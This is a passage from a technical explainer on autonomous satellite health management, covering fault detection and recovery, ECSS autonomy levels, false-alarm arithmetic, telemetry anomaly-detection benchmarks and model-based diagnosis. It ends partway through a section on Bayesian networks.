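# Autonomous Satellite Health Management: Safety Assurance and Unsupervised Responses

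## What satellite health management does and why people are often absent

Satellite health management is everything a spacecraft and its operators do to assess the spacecraft's condition, anticipate failures and respond to them. On Earth, the operators and their computers, together known as "the ground", read telemetry, which is the set of measurements a spacecraft records about itself and transmits, such as temperatures, voltages and switch positions. On board, functions known as fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) notice a fault, locate it and act on it. NASA documents often call roughly the same thing "fault protection" or "fault management". On most satellites now flying, these functions follow fixed rules that engineers wrote before launch.

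A fault is a defect or wrong state in a component, in software or in a stored setting. According to the *Glossary of terms* (2023) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a fault is a state, while a failure is the event that leaves an item unable to do its job. A valve with a worn seal can be faulty for months before it fails. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what engineers expect, whether or not a fault caused it. A battery that runs warmer than predicted may be wearing out, or the prediction may have been poor. On-board software can only measure anomalies, so any conclusion that a fault caused one is an inference, and it is sometimes wrong.

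### How the parts depend on one another

The power system collects energy with solar panels and stores it in a battery for use when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow. Attitude control keeps the satellite's orientation, or attitude, correct, using sensors to find the Sun or the stars and spinning wheels or small thrusters to turn the satellite. Heaters, radiators and insulation keep each part within the temperatures it can survive. The radio sends telemetry to the ground and receives commands, and the computer runs all of these systems and stores the data.

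None of these parts can work for long without the others. Suppose a reaction wheel fails and the satellite can no longer keep its panels pointed at the Sun. The battery must then carry the whole load. If it holds 200 usable watt-hours and the satellite draws 100 watts, it will last two hours. As the charge falls, the heaters turn off and propellant lines may freeze. The radio shuts down, so the ground can no longer send commands to help. The computer and attitude sensors also lose power, and the satellite needs both to find the Sun again. The failure of one wheel has ended the mission, even though the panels, battery and radio all worked when it started.

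The chain can also start with a computer that restarts at the wrong moment, which may stop the steering, or with a short circuit in a camera, which can drain the battery even when the panels are in full sunlight. Engineers therefore care a great deal about how long a problem takes to spread. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) defines the "time to criticality" as the time a failure's effects take to travel from their origin to the point where they irrevocably compromise a goal of the system. In the example, it is about two hours.

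### Why the ground cannot always act

Operators cannot watch a satellite in low orbit continuously, so two hours may not be enough time for them to respond. At a height of 500 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays above any one station's horizon for at most about 12 minutes. Because the Earth turns underneath the orbit, a single station at middle latitudes gets only a few passes a day. Many operators rent more stations, but gaps remain. If the drifting satellite loses the Sun just after a pass and the next pass is three hours away, its battery will run out before operators can contact it.

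Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stay in view of the same ground station day and night, but staffing limits when people can respond to them. A team on ordinary office hours works 40 of the week's 168 hours, so an alarm at 5 pm on Friday waits 64 hours until the team returns at 9 am on Monday. Round-the-clock shifts close that gap but cost more, and as large constellations grow, each shift has to monitor more spacecraft. In *Space AI*, a survey of artificial intelligence in spaceflight, Wang (2025) lists the scale of large constellations, communication delay and time-critical decisions as reasons why continuous human oversight is no longer enough for many missions.

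In deep space, operators can't respond quickly because radio signals are limited by the speed of light. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, so operators learn of a problem minutes after it happens, and their correction takes about as long to arrive. For Jupiter, the one-way delay is between half an hour and an hour. *Health Monitoring in Small Satellite Design* (Okolo, 2019) gives the example of a planetary rover that develops a serious fault far from its base. The delay rules out a diagnosis from Earth, so the rover has to diagnose the fault and drive back on its own.

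The European standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, now in force as ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), covers how long a spacecraft must manage alone. It leaves most such times to each mission, which must weigh how long an outage it can accept, how much station coverage it expects and how long ground contact might be lost unexpectedly. For deep space missions, the typical figure for carrying on normal operations without contact is 10 days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun is almost directly between the Earth and the spacecraft and disrupts the radio link. Conjunctions interrupt commanding at Mars for about two weeks, so the total there is more than three weeks.

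ECSS also requires spacecraft to respond to unplanned gaps in contact. If no command arrives within a set period, the spacecraft must start a recovery by itself, for instance by reconfiguring its radio equipment. Its receiver may have failed, in which case operators could not tell it about the failure. But a fault at the ground station would also stop commands from arriving, and the spacecraft would then reconfigure a working radio.

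### The health management loop

*Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes fault management as a control loop above the ordinary ones that keep the satellite pointed. This upper loop checks whether ordinary control still works and, if not, tries to return the satellite to a state that ordinary control can handle. The steps are to detect a problem, find the cause, forecast what will follow, choose a response, act, and check the result.

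Johnson and colleagues give the example of a satellite turning to face a new target. It rotates more slowly than the flight software expects, which sets off a monitor, an on-board check that compares a measurement with a limit or a model and can trigger a response. This step, called detection, does not identify the cause. A thruster valve may have stuck shut, debris may be blocking a propellant line, or a valve further up the line may have closed because of a stray command. Okolo divides the search for the cause into finding which part is at fault and how severe the fault is. The answers narrow the choice of remedy.

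The forecast predicts what will happen if the satellite does nothing for a while. If the satellite can safely keep turning slowly until the next pass, the ground can take over then, but if its panels will lose the Sun in twenty minutes, it cannot wait. Many satellites carry no forecasting software, and on those the engineers decided in advance which monitors should trigger an immediate response.

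The next step is to choose a response, meaning an action the spacecraft takes by itself after a monitor fires. In the example, the obvious response is to switch to a second set of thrusters. But Bajwa points out in *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* that designers may reasonably leave very unlikely or very mild failures without any automatic response. After acting, the satellite has to find out whether the action helped. Johnson and colleagues describe a spacecraft that uses each attempted repair to test where the fault lies. When an actuator does not move, the software switches to the spare actuator and waits for motion, then tries the spare control electronics and waits again, and finally changes computers.

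All of this is a race. The time that counts runs from the first effect of the failure to the completion of the response, and it includes every delay in detecting, diagnosing and deciding. A perfect response that finishes after the battery is flat has no value. The steps also multiply. Johnson and colleagues compute the chance that a loop protects its goal as a product of conditional probabilities, which in simplified form is:

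P(goal kept) = P(the monitor can sense this failure) × P(it does) × P(correct diagnosis) × P(correct choice) × P(the response works in time)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If every factor is 95 percent, the product is about 77 percent, so the chain fails in nearly a quarter of cases. The product leaves out the harm done by a false alarm, in which a monitor fires although no fault is present. Johnson and colleagues count that harm separately and subtract it from the benefit.

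### Levels of autonomy in the European standard

How much of the loop runs on board varies from mission to mission. ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for running the mission, E1 to E4. ECSS (2008) also defined two levels for handling failures, F1 and F2. The 2025 issue, which replaced it, keeps the E levels but drops the F1 and F2 table, though the distinction between F1 and F2 is still useful. The examples below follow one imaginary satellite that photographs the Earth.

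| Level | What happens on board | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls the mission in real time; stored commands serve safety only | An operator switches the camera on during a pass; a stored command switches it off later in case the link drops |
| E2 | The satellite carries out a plan that the ground made | Operators send up a week's list of pictures, and the camera takes each at its set time, cloud or no cloud |
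| E3 | Events on board start stored procedures | A sensor registers a flash of lightning, and a stored procedure starts a burst of pictures |
| E4 | The satellite replans to reach a goal | Operators ask for clear views of ten harbours by Friday; the software finds the first under cloud and reorders the rest |
| F1 (2008 only) | After a failure, the satellite isolates the faulty part and reaches a safe state | A wheel fails; the satellite switches it off, stops taking pictures, faces the Sun and waits |
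| F2 (2008 only) | After a failure, the satellite returns to normal work | A wheel fails; the satellite brings in the spare and goes on taking pictures |

The E and F scales measure different things. A satellite can follow a rigid weekly plan (E2) and still swap in a spare reaction wheel without help (F2), while one that replans its own observations may stop and wait as soon as it detects a fault.

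F1 corresponds to a fail-safe policy, under which the spacecraft stops its mission after a fault and protects itself. F2 corresponds to a fail-operational policy, under which it reconfigures and carries on. Under a fail-safe policy, the spacecraft usually enters safe mode, a minimal configuration in which it waits for ground controllers, normally with its solar panels facing the Sun and its radio receiver on. The 2008 issue applied its recovery requirements only to missions at level F2. The 2025 issue combines the two policies. It requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations through failures that its fail-operational functions cover, and to survive in safe mode after a failure from which it cannot recover alone. Each project still adapts the standard to its own needs, so not every small satellite has to carry a spare for everything.

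### Automatic, autonomous and learned behaviour

ECSS defines on-board autonomy as the ability to manage normal or emergency operations for a given time without intervention from the ground. Even a simple timer meets this definition. A stricter definition is useful because fixed rules, planners and neural networks fail in different ways.

An automatic response follows a fixed rule, such as switching off a list of equipment when the battery voltage drops below a limit. Engineers can read the rule before launch and know what it will do for any given reading, though not whether the reading will be correct. An autonomous response chooses among options. For the same low voltage, the software might compare turning the panels, switching off the camera and postponing a transmission, then pick whichever keeps the most of the mission going. Bajwa's scale of spacecraft autonomy, which runs from 0 to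 10, makes roughly this distinction between levels 3 and 4. Level 3 covers scripted responses to failures, with safe mode if needed, and at level 4 the vehicle plans its own trajectory and manages its own resources around the failure.

Engineers fit a learned component to data instead of writing out its rules. The component may have little freedom. For example, a learned detector that flags odd battery readings can feed a fixed rule, which leaves the response as a whole hardly more autonomous than before. According to Okolo, learning has two weaknesses for diagnosis: examples of faulty behaviour are scarce, and the resulting model's diagnoses come without explanations. Runtime assurance can contain a learned controller by having a simple, trusted monitor override it before the satellite leaves a set of safe states.

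### Acting on wrong information

Fixed rules and learned controllers both act on measurements, which can be wrong. A monitor that fires on a bad reading sets off a response to a failure that does not exist. Johnson and colleagues note that this response can itself cause the loss of redundancy, scientific data or the whole mission. Bajwa records that the Kepler space telescope went through several safing events caused only by sensor noise.

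ECSS asks designers to set monitor limits that avoid false triggering "while not compromising mission safety". These aims conflict, because a looser limit gives fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. The standard also requires that the spacecraft stay safe even if a recovery action fails. That requirement does not settle the harder case, in which the action runs as designed but the reason for triggering it was wrong.

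Some mistakes of this kind are easy to reverse. If the software switches to a spare radio for no reason, operators on the ground can switch back at the next pass. But no later command can undo an irreversible action, such as burning propellant or firing a one-time release device. For example, if a faulty sensor reports a spin that isn't there and the software fires the thrusters to stop it, the satellite starts spinning and loses propellant. An operator watching the telemetry might have noticed that a second sensor gave a different reading and sent a command to stop. But the response is automatic because an operator may be absent, and waiting for one would make it useless in the emergencies it was built for.

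## Detecting that something is wrong

Whether an automatic response helps or harms depends first on the monitor that triggers it. The simplest monitors compare one reading with a threshold. The most complex are neural networks that process dozens of measurements at once, and they can catch faults that simple monitors miss. Any monitor must also avoid false alarms, which has proved harder on real telemetry than catching faults.

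### Limits on a single measurement

A fixed limit checks whether one measurement, such as battery temperature, is within a range that engineers chose beforehand. This needs almost no computing power, and an operator can see at once which reading caused the alarm, but it misses any abnormal behavior that stays within the range.

In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) marked 196 unusual events, some of them faults and some planned operations, in 14 years of telemetry from a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite. They called an event "local" if all its readings stayed within the range that the same channel, or stream of measurements, had shown in normal operation. Fixed limits wide enough not to trigger in normal operation cannot catch local events, so even perfectly chosen limits would miss 83 of the 196 events,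 or 42 percent. On a second satellite, 59 of 644 events (9 percent) were local.

Faults are hard to detect partly because normal readings depend on what the satellite is doing. A solar panel produces no current in the Earth's shadow, but in sunlight a zero reading means that the panel has failed or points the wrong way. A fixed limit has to accept zero in both cases. A mode-dependent limit checks the measurement against the range for the satellite's current mode, so it catches the fault in sunlight.

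A check whose limits change with the satellite's mode depends on correct information about that mode. If the on-board orbit data are wrong, the software may apply the shadow limits in sunlight and miss a fault, or apply the sunlight limits in shadow and raise a false alarm on every orbit. Mode changes also cause problems because temperatures take minutes to settle after the satellite leaves the shadow. Engineers often suspend the check during that time, so it can miss faults that occur then. The check also needs many settings. With eight modes each, 500 monitors need 4,000 ranges, all of which must be correct.

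### Waiting for repeated exceedances

Sensors are noisy, so a healthy part will now and then give a reading beyond its limit. Suppose that a monitor samples once a second and that each sample has a 0.001 chance of a false exceedance. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the monitor fires about 86 times a day with nothing wrong. The usual remedy is a repeated-exceedance filter, which takes in the yes-or-no results of the limit check and raises an alarm only after several exceedances in a row. With three in a row, the numbers become:

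- One monitor: 86,400 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00009 false alarms a day
- 500 monitors: 500 × 0.0000864 ≈ 0.043 false alarms a day, or one in about 23 days

The filter delays the alarm by only two seconds after the first exceedance, but it misses any fault that lasts for less than three samples. Intermittent faults take longer to detect. If a loose connector randomly pushes half of the readings over the limit, it takes 14 seconds on average to get three in a row.

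The calculation multiplies the three chances together, which is valid only if the noise in each sample is independent of the noise in the one before. Real disturbances often last several seconds, such as when a heater switches on and pulls the supply voltage down or a reflection shines into a Sun sensor. Suppose false exceedances still make up 0.001 of all samples, but each one has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. The exceedances then come in about 43 runs a day, a quarter of which last at least three samples, so the monitor fires about 11 times a day. With 500 monitors, that makes about 5,400 false alarms a day, or one every 16 seconds instead of one every 23 days. Even if that chance is only 10 percent, the 500 monitors produce about 390 false alarms a day.

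Even with a longer filter that requires ten exceedances in a row, the 50 percent case produces about 42 false alarms a day across the satellite, and every real alarm comes nine seconds after the first exceedance. The same noise can also affect several monitors at once. A dip in the supply voltage may disturb every sensor on that supply, so that twenty monitors fire together. Shared noise doesn't change the average number of alarms per day, but the burst looks like a serious failure affecting many parts.

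The filter cannot correct for a wrongly set limit. If the low-voltage limit is 28 volts on a supply that normally sits at 27.5, every sample violates the limit and the monitor fires on the third. Requiring more samples would only delay the alarm. NASA's Moon orbiter Lunar Trailblazer flew with a wrong voltage limit. Measuring the sensor's noise more carefully would not expose such an error, because the sensor works and the mistake is in a table of settings. A limit that is far too loose is even harder to notice because the monitor never fires.

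### Comparing readings with each other and with a prediction

Many satellites carry two or three sensors for the same quantity. The software compares their readings and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. If two sensors disagree, it can't tell which is wrong, but with three it can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. Requiring at least two of three sensors to exceed a limit can also reduce false alarms without delaying detection. If each sensor independently has a 0.001 chance of a false exceedance per sample, at least two exceed the limit together in about three samples per million. At one sample per second, that is about one false alarm every four days.

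Comparing sensors reliably detects a faulty one only if the sensors are independent. Three gyroscopes of the same design may share a software error and give the same wrong reading. Agreement also doesn't show that the part being measured is healthy. Three working thermometers on an overheating battery will agree, so the satellite still needs temperature limits to detect the problem.

Instead of using a second sensor, the software can compare a measurement with a prediction. It predicts the value from the commands the satellite has received and a model of how the satellite should react, and raises an alarm if the difference between the measured and predicted values, known as the residual, is too large. For example, if a satellite with a moment of inertia of 100 kg·m² starts from rest and its wheels apply a torque of 0.02 newton-metres for a minute, it should then be turning at 0.02 × 60 /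 100 = 0.012 radians per second, or about 0.7 degrees per second. A measured rate of 0.5 degrees per second would pass any sensible fixed limit, but the residual of 0.2 shows that something is slowing the turn.

Residuals include the model's errors. After the satellite has burned much of its propellant, its moment of inertia may have fallen to 80 kg·m². The same torque now turns it at almost 0.9 degrees per second, and a monitor that still uses the old value finds a residual of nearly 0.2 degrees per second on a healthy satellite. Engineers can raise the threshold to tolerate this error, but then the monitor also misses a real fault that produces a residual of the same size. A large residual also doesn't show whether the sensor or the prediction is wrong, so the software has to choose which to trust. The software on the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi rejected sensor data that disagreed with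 its own estimate.

### Learned detectors

Many measurements have no convenient formula, so a learned detector learns normal behaviour from past telemetry instead. It usually takes a window of recent readings from many channels and outputs an anomaly score, which rises as the window looks less like the training data. An alarm is triggered when the score crosses a threshold.

There are several ways to compute the score. A forecasting network predicts the next readings and scores the residual, as in the previous example but with a learned model. An autoencoder compresses the window into a short list of numbers, rebuilds the window from that list, and scores the rebuilding error, which tends to be large for patterns absent from the training data. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives high scores to points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.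 All three can work without labelled faults, but a classifier learns from examples that people have marked as normal or anomalous, and it may miss kinds of fault that the examples do not include.

Methods that don't use labels have the opposite weakness. They react to anything rare, whether or not it is harmful. *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2025) reports that, while ESA was preparing the benchmark, machine learning engineers found outliers that were missing from the operators' anomaly reports. Most were planned manoeuvres and other expected events, which nobody had reported because nothing was wrong. A commanded reset can look much like an unexpected one, but only the unexpected reset is an anomaly.

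The operators agreed to a compromise in which a detector may raise an alarm the first time a new kind of "rare nominal event" occurs, but not when similar events follow. They also wanted the detector to identify the affected channels and to give a clear yes or no rather than only a score. Kotowski and colleagues knew of no existing algorithm that met all nine of the requirements they drew up. Every operator they consulted said the main problem with existing detectors was too many false alarms.

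### Why the benchmark counts events

This work produced ESA's Anomaly Detection Benchmark, the largest public collection of labelled spacecraft telemetry. In *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues compare detectors on two of its three missions. Mission 1 has 76 channels over 14 years, with 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events. Mission 2 has 100 channels over three and a half years, with 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. The researchers train each detector on the first half of a mission and test it on the second. The benchmark also includes subsets for simpler experiments, with six channels from Mission 1 and eleven from Mission 2.

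Grading a detector by how many samples it labels correctly can hide missed anomalies and false alarms. In an invented example, a satellite records one sample every 30 seconds for a year, about 1.05 million in all. It has ten anomalies, one lasting ten days and the other nine lasting ten minutes each. The detector catches all of the long one, misses the nine short ones, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the normal samples, scattered one at a time through the year.

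| Measure | Counting samples | Counting events |
|---|---|---|
| Share of anomalies found (recall) | 99.4% | 10% |
| Share of alarms that are right (precision) | 96.6% | 0.1% |

The detector scores very well when measured by sample, with an overall accuracy of 99.9 percent, but operators get about 1,000 false alarms in the year, nearly three a day, and only one real alarm. The long anomaly supplies almost all the anomalous samples, so the per-sample scores hide both the missed events and the false alarms.

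Published results can mislead in the same way. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.90 and a recall of 0.01 on the small subset of Mission 1 for a graph attention network, a network that learns how channels influence each other. A reader who looked only at accuracy would choose a detector that finds almost no anomalies. The paper's formula for accuracy counts events and can never give a value above the recall, so the 0.90 must come from a different calculation, probably one that counts samples.

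ESA's benchmark therefore counts an event as found if an alarm overlaps any part of it, however briefly. Operators told the team that any overlap is enough to start an investigation. This rule alone has a loophole, since a detector that raised one unbroken alarm for the whole mission would find every event and produce no separate false ones. So the benchmark multiplies precision by the share of normal time that is free of alarms:

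Precision = [true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)] × (1 − time under false alarm / total normal time)

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The F0.5 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to precision, in line with the operators' complaint. The unbroken alarm now has a precision of zero.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

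The benchmark's baselines include NASA's forecasting detector Telemanom, which the benchmark team adapted and combined with "pruning", a step that discards weaker detections. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) describes tests of another forecasting network and a version shrunk to run in 59 kilobytes of memory. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that used no labels and was retrained every month on the previous month's data. The scores below come from different test periods and set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

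| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned Telemanom | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Forecasting network | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.998 | 0.723 | 0.927 |
| Forecasting network, 59 KB | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.888 |
| Isolation forest on windows | Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Pruned Telemanom | Mission 1, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
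| Principal components | Mission 2, all channels | 0.064 | 0.997 | 0.079 |
| Monthly retraining | Mission 1, all channels | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.700 |
| Monthly retraining | Mission 2, all channels | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.698 |

The most important result here is the drop in performance from six channels to the full set, where pruned Telemanom goes from almost no false alarms to roughly nineteen for every real event. More channels give more chances for a false alarm, as with the 500 monitors, and because the channels influence each other, a false detection in one often spreads to others. Real satellites have thousands of channels, and Kotowski and colleagues conclude that widely used detectors, even after adaptation, are not yet suitable for effective deployment. Simple limits do no better. A stand-in for them, which flags values more than five standard deviations from the mean, scores 0.003 on all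 of Mission 1.

Much of the best score in the table, 0.949 for the isolation forest, comes from alarms about planned operations. The small subset of Mission 2 consists mainly of rare nominal events with sudden, large jumps, and the score counts finding them as a success. When the team looked at the nine real anomalies in the Mission 2 test data separately, no baseline accurately identified all of them. Still, an isolation forest takes little compute, and Traoré and Kaul (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, also found in early tests on this benchmark that simple methods of this kind did better than more advanced ones.

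The forecasting network of Goetze and colleagues is the most promising of these for use on board. Its small version needs 0.36 percent of the memory of a typical CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, and almost never raises a false alarm on its six channels. But it misses 38 percent of the events, compared with 28 percent for the full-sized version. That miss rate may be acceptable if the network is added to conventional limits, but not if it replaces them.

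Labels help a great deal with the harder problem of many channels. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes a system that came third in ESA's public challenge on the data-science platform Kaggle, with an F0.5 of 0.853 on hidden data from Mission 1. The system cuts each channel into short segments, compares these with the shapes of past anomalies, and combines the results for all the channels. A later variant reached 0.900, but it was identified as the best after the hidden scores were known, and other variants scored as low as 0.243. The challenge also counted rare nominal events as targets, so even a system with a perfect score would have raised alarms that operators do not want.

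Alcarria and colleagues designed a detector for a new satellite, which has no labelled anomalies. The detector starts work in the second month, and its scores of about 0.70 are far above the all-channel baselines. They compare it with PitIA, a 2025 industrial system that also works without labels and scored 0.424 on Mission 1 and 0.882 on Mission 2 with a fixed training period. One weakness of their test is that they chose a different type of detector for each mission after studying the statistics of the complete data, including months that the detector had not yet reached.

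The larger problem is how much time the detector spends in false alarm. The method sets its threshold so that about 1 percent of scores should exceed it, but the detector flagged 2.3 percent of normal time on Mission 1 and 19.9 percent on Mission 2, or nearly five hours a day. The excess may come partly from merging alarms less than six hours apart, which reduces the number of false alarms but can make each one longer. The F0.5 of 0.698 barely reflects this excess, although the formula includes a penalty for time under false alarm. A person might tolerate a few long, vague alarms, but an automatic response could start during any of them.

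OPS-SAT-AD is a smaller public benchmark with an easier task. *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts cut 2,123 segments from nine telemetry channels of OPS-SAT, an ESA CubeSat that flew from 2019 to 2024, and labelled each as normal or anomalous. Detectors only have to classify these ready-made segments, so the benchmark does not score how well they detect events in continuous telemetry. Of the 30 methods in the paper, a small neural network trained on labels did best. In a test of 529 segments, it raised four false alarms and missed eight anomalies, for a precision of 0.963 and recall of 0.929. The most precise method trained without labels reached 0.985 but found only 57.5 percent of the anomalies.

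These figures depend on the share of segments that are anomalous, which is a fifth here and far lower on a healthy satellite. The neural network raised four false alarms on 416 normal segments, a rate of about 1 percent. If only one segment in a thousand were anomalous, the same network would raise about ten false alarms for each true alarm, and its precision would fall from 96 percent to about 9 percent.

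### Explaining an alarm to an operator

When a fixed limit triggers an alarm, the operator knows which reading was too high. A neural network that monitors 16 channels at once gives only a score, so the operator has to search for the reason. Operators in the ESA project ranked identifying the affected parts second only to detecting events without false alarms, but the baselines do it poorly. In the 2024 preprint by Kotowski and colleagues, pruned Telemanom had a precision of 0.267 for identifying affected channels on all channels of Mission 1, so roughly three in four of the channels it flagged were unrelated to the event.

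In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) try to get an explanation from the detector itself. They use recorded telemetry from an ESA Earth observation satellite with four reaction wheels, each supplying four channels. An autoencoder with about two million parameters compresses each window of 16 samples from all 16 channels into 256 numbers, then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the window is classed as anomalous. They set the threshold to keep the false-positive rate below 0.001, the same figure as in the 500-monitor example. At that rate, their test set of 120,000 normal windows could still produce up to 120 false alarms.

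Each alarm starts a second calculation, which produces what they call a "peephole". It looks at the layer of the network that computes the 256 numbers and works in three steps:

1. It reduces the layer's input to 50 numbers, keeping the combinations that affect the layer's output most.
2. It compares these numbers with 50 clusters found in earlier data and computes the probability that the window belongs to each.
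3. It looks up which kinds of anomaly were common in each cluster among labelled examples, and weights them by those probabilities.

Suppose a window belongs to cluster A with probability 0.8 and to cluster B with probability 0.2. If 90 percent of the labelled examples in A and 30 percent of those in B were sudden steps, the peephole gives "step" a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The same method can assign probabilities to the four wheels instead. An operator would see the 16 measurements over time, the anomaly score below them, and a coloured strip showing which kind of anomaly each window resembles. These outputs describe the shape or location of a disturbance, but the operator still has to work out its physical cause.

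Nearly all the measured results come from artificial faults. Capelli and colleagues added noise, constant offsets, spikes, steps and distortions of the signal's frequencies to normal telemetry. They report the AUC, the probability that an anomalous window gets a higher score than a normal one. It was 1.00 for all five types when the fault affected every channel, and 0.97 for one type when it affected a single wheel. These values are excellent, but each artificial fault carried as much energy as the normal signal, and a bearing that wears out over months begins with much smaller changes. Capelli and colleagues cite such slow degradation as one reason to move beyond fixed thresholds.

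The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. With all channels affected, the peepholes separated most fault types but partly confused frequency distortions with noise and steps. With a single wheel affected, they also tended to confuse offsets with steps. For the one real anomaly shown in the paper, the peepholes indicated an offset or a step, which matched the telemetry.

Identifying the affected wheel was harder. The peepholes located spikes and noise correctly on all four wheels, but for the other three types they strongly favoured the first wheel, whichever one was affected. Capelli and colleagues present this as a use of the method, because it exposed a bias in the autoencoder that was not apparent from the near-perfect detection scores. The bias also shows the risk of using such explanations to start a response, since software could switch off a healthy wheel and leave the faulty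 one running.

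## Finding the cause and predicting failure

A low-voltage alarm shows that a satellite's power supply has a problem but doesn't identify the cause, which determines whether the battery should be charged more or less. Suppose the battery has eight lithium-ion cells in series. A full cell is at 4.2 volts, so the charger stops at 33.6 volts. If the voltage is falling because the panels have turned away from the Sun, the battery needs all the charge it can get. But if one cell has short-circuited, charging to 33.6 volts pushes the other seven to 4.8 volts each, which can overheat and destroy them.

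Different causes require different responses, and a wrong guess about the cause can make the problem worse. For example, a satellite that switches off its reaction wheels to save power can no longer use them to turn its panels back to the Sun.

### Fault tables

The simplest way to find a cause is to write down before launch how each fault should change the readings. In this example, all five faults produce a low voltage reading.

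| Fault | Panel current | Load current | Battery temperature | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels point away from the Sun | Low | Normal | Normal | Turn the satellite |
| Half the panel has failed | Low | Normal | Normal | Reduce the load |
| Short circuit in the camera | Normal | High | Normal | Switch off the camera |
| Short circuit in a battery cell | Normal | Normal | High | Lower the charging limit |
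| Voltage sensor reads too low | Normal | Normal | Normal | Ignore the sensor |

Okolo calls a system diagnosable if its measurements can single out every fault. This system isn't diagnosable because the first two rows are identical, and the satellite needs a Sun sensor to tell those two faults apart. The order in which readings change can also help identify a fault. For example, a short circuit in the camera raises the load current at once, while the voltage keeps falling for minutes afterwards.

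The table assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. Twenty components that can each be working or failed have more than a million possible combinations, too many to list. If no prepared recovery action fits, a conventional spacecraft enters safe mode. The *VeriFIM study*, an ESA-funded project by the University of Piemonte Orientale, argues that safe mode is not always adequate for an autonomous spacecraft, partly because the spacecraft's sensors reveal only part of its state.

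### Searching for a consistent explanation

Engineers can instead describe how each component behaves when it works and when it fails, and let software derive the symptoms. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* introduced one such system, NASA's Livingstone, in the 1990s. Like a residual check, Livingstone compares the sensor readings with a prediction based on the spacecraft's commands. If they disagree, it searches for combinations of faults that are consistent with the readings, starting with the most likely.

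Suppose the software commands the camera off while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, but the measured load current stays high. The camera's relay has stuck, the current sensor is wrong, or both. If a relay sticks once in 1,000 commands and the sensor fails once in 10,000, the search returns the stuck relay first, then the failed sensor, then both together, at one in 10 million. It can skip every combination in which both parts work, because it has already found that those contradict the reading. If the battery voltage also keeps falling faster than it should with the camera off, a bad current sensor alone cannot explain the readings.

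Livingstone's models use qualitative values such as "low" and "normal" instead of volts. This keeps the search small, but a battery that loses one percent of its capacity each month can stay "normal" for years. The software also cannot identify a fault mechanism that is not in the model. NASA flew Livingstone on the Deep Space 1 probe as part of the Remote Agent experiment. Its successor, Livingstone 2, reached orbit on the Earth Observing One satellite in 2004 (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, 2005, *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*). These flights show that such software can run on a spacecraft, but two experiments are too few to establish how often it would correctly diagnose real, unplanned faults.

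### Using the timing of symptoms

A failure propagation graph adds time to the model. Its arrows run from each fault to the symptoms it causes, and each arrow carries the shortest and longest delay that engineers expect. For the example satellite, two of the paths might be:

- Camera short circuit → load-current alarm within 1 second → low-voltage alarm 5 to 15 minutes later
- Panel regulator failure → panel-current alarm within 1 second → low-voltage alarm 40 to 90 minutes later

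If the panel-current alarm comes at 12:00 and the low-voltage alarm at 12:08, a regulator fault alone cannot explain both, because the voltage fell before the 40-minute minimum delay had passed. If no low-voltage alarm has come by 13:30, the panel-current sensor may be faulty. Following the same graph forwards gives an estimate of how long the satellite has before the next effect. But the delays depend on the battery's charge when the fault begins. A half-empty battery may reach the low-voltage limit in 20 minutes, and software that strictly applied the 40-minute minimum would reject the true cause.

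Probabilities avoid such hard cut-offs. In *Bayesian Belief Networks in Reliability*, Portinale models an electricity grid in which each line is normal, overloaded or failed. When one of several parallel lines fails, the others become overloaded, which raises their failure rates. The model computes the probability that each line is in each state over time. Two regulators that share a satellite's load could fail one after the other in the same way.

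### Bayesian networks

Portinale's grid model is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Given some readings, the network computes how likely each cause is, based on how well that cause explains the alarm and how common it is.

The following invented numbers are for one orbit of the example satellite. To keep the sum short, they leave out the other faults.

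| Explanation | Probability before alarm | Chance of a low-voltage alarm | Product | Probability after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorted cell | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1.7% |
| Panels off the Sun | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 15.0% |
| No fault | 0.9989 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 83.3% |

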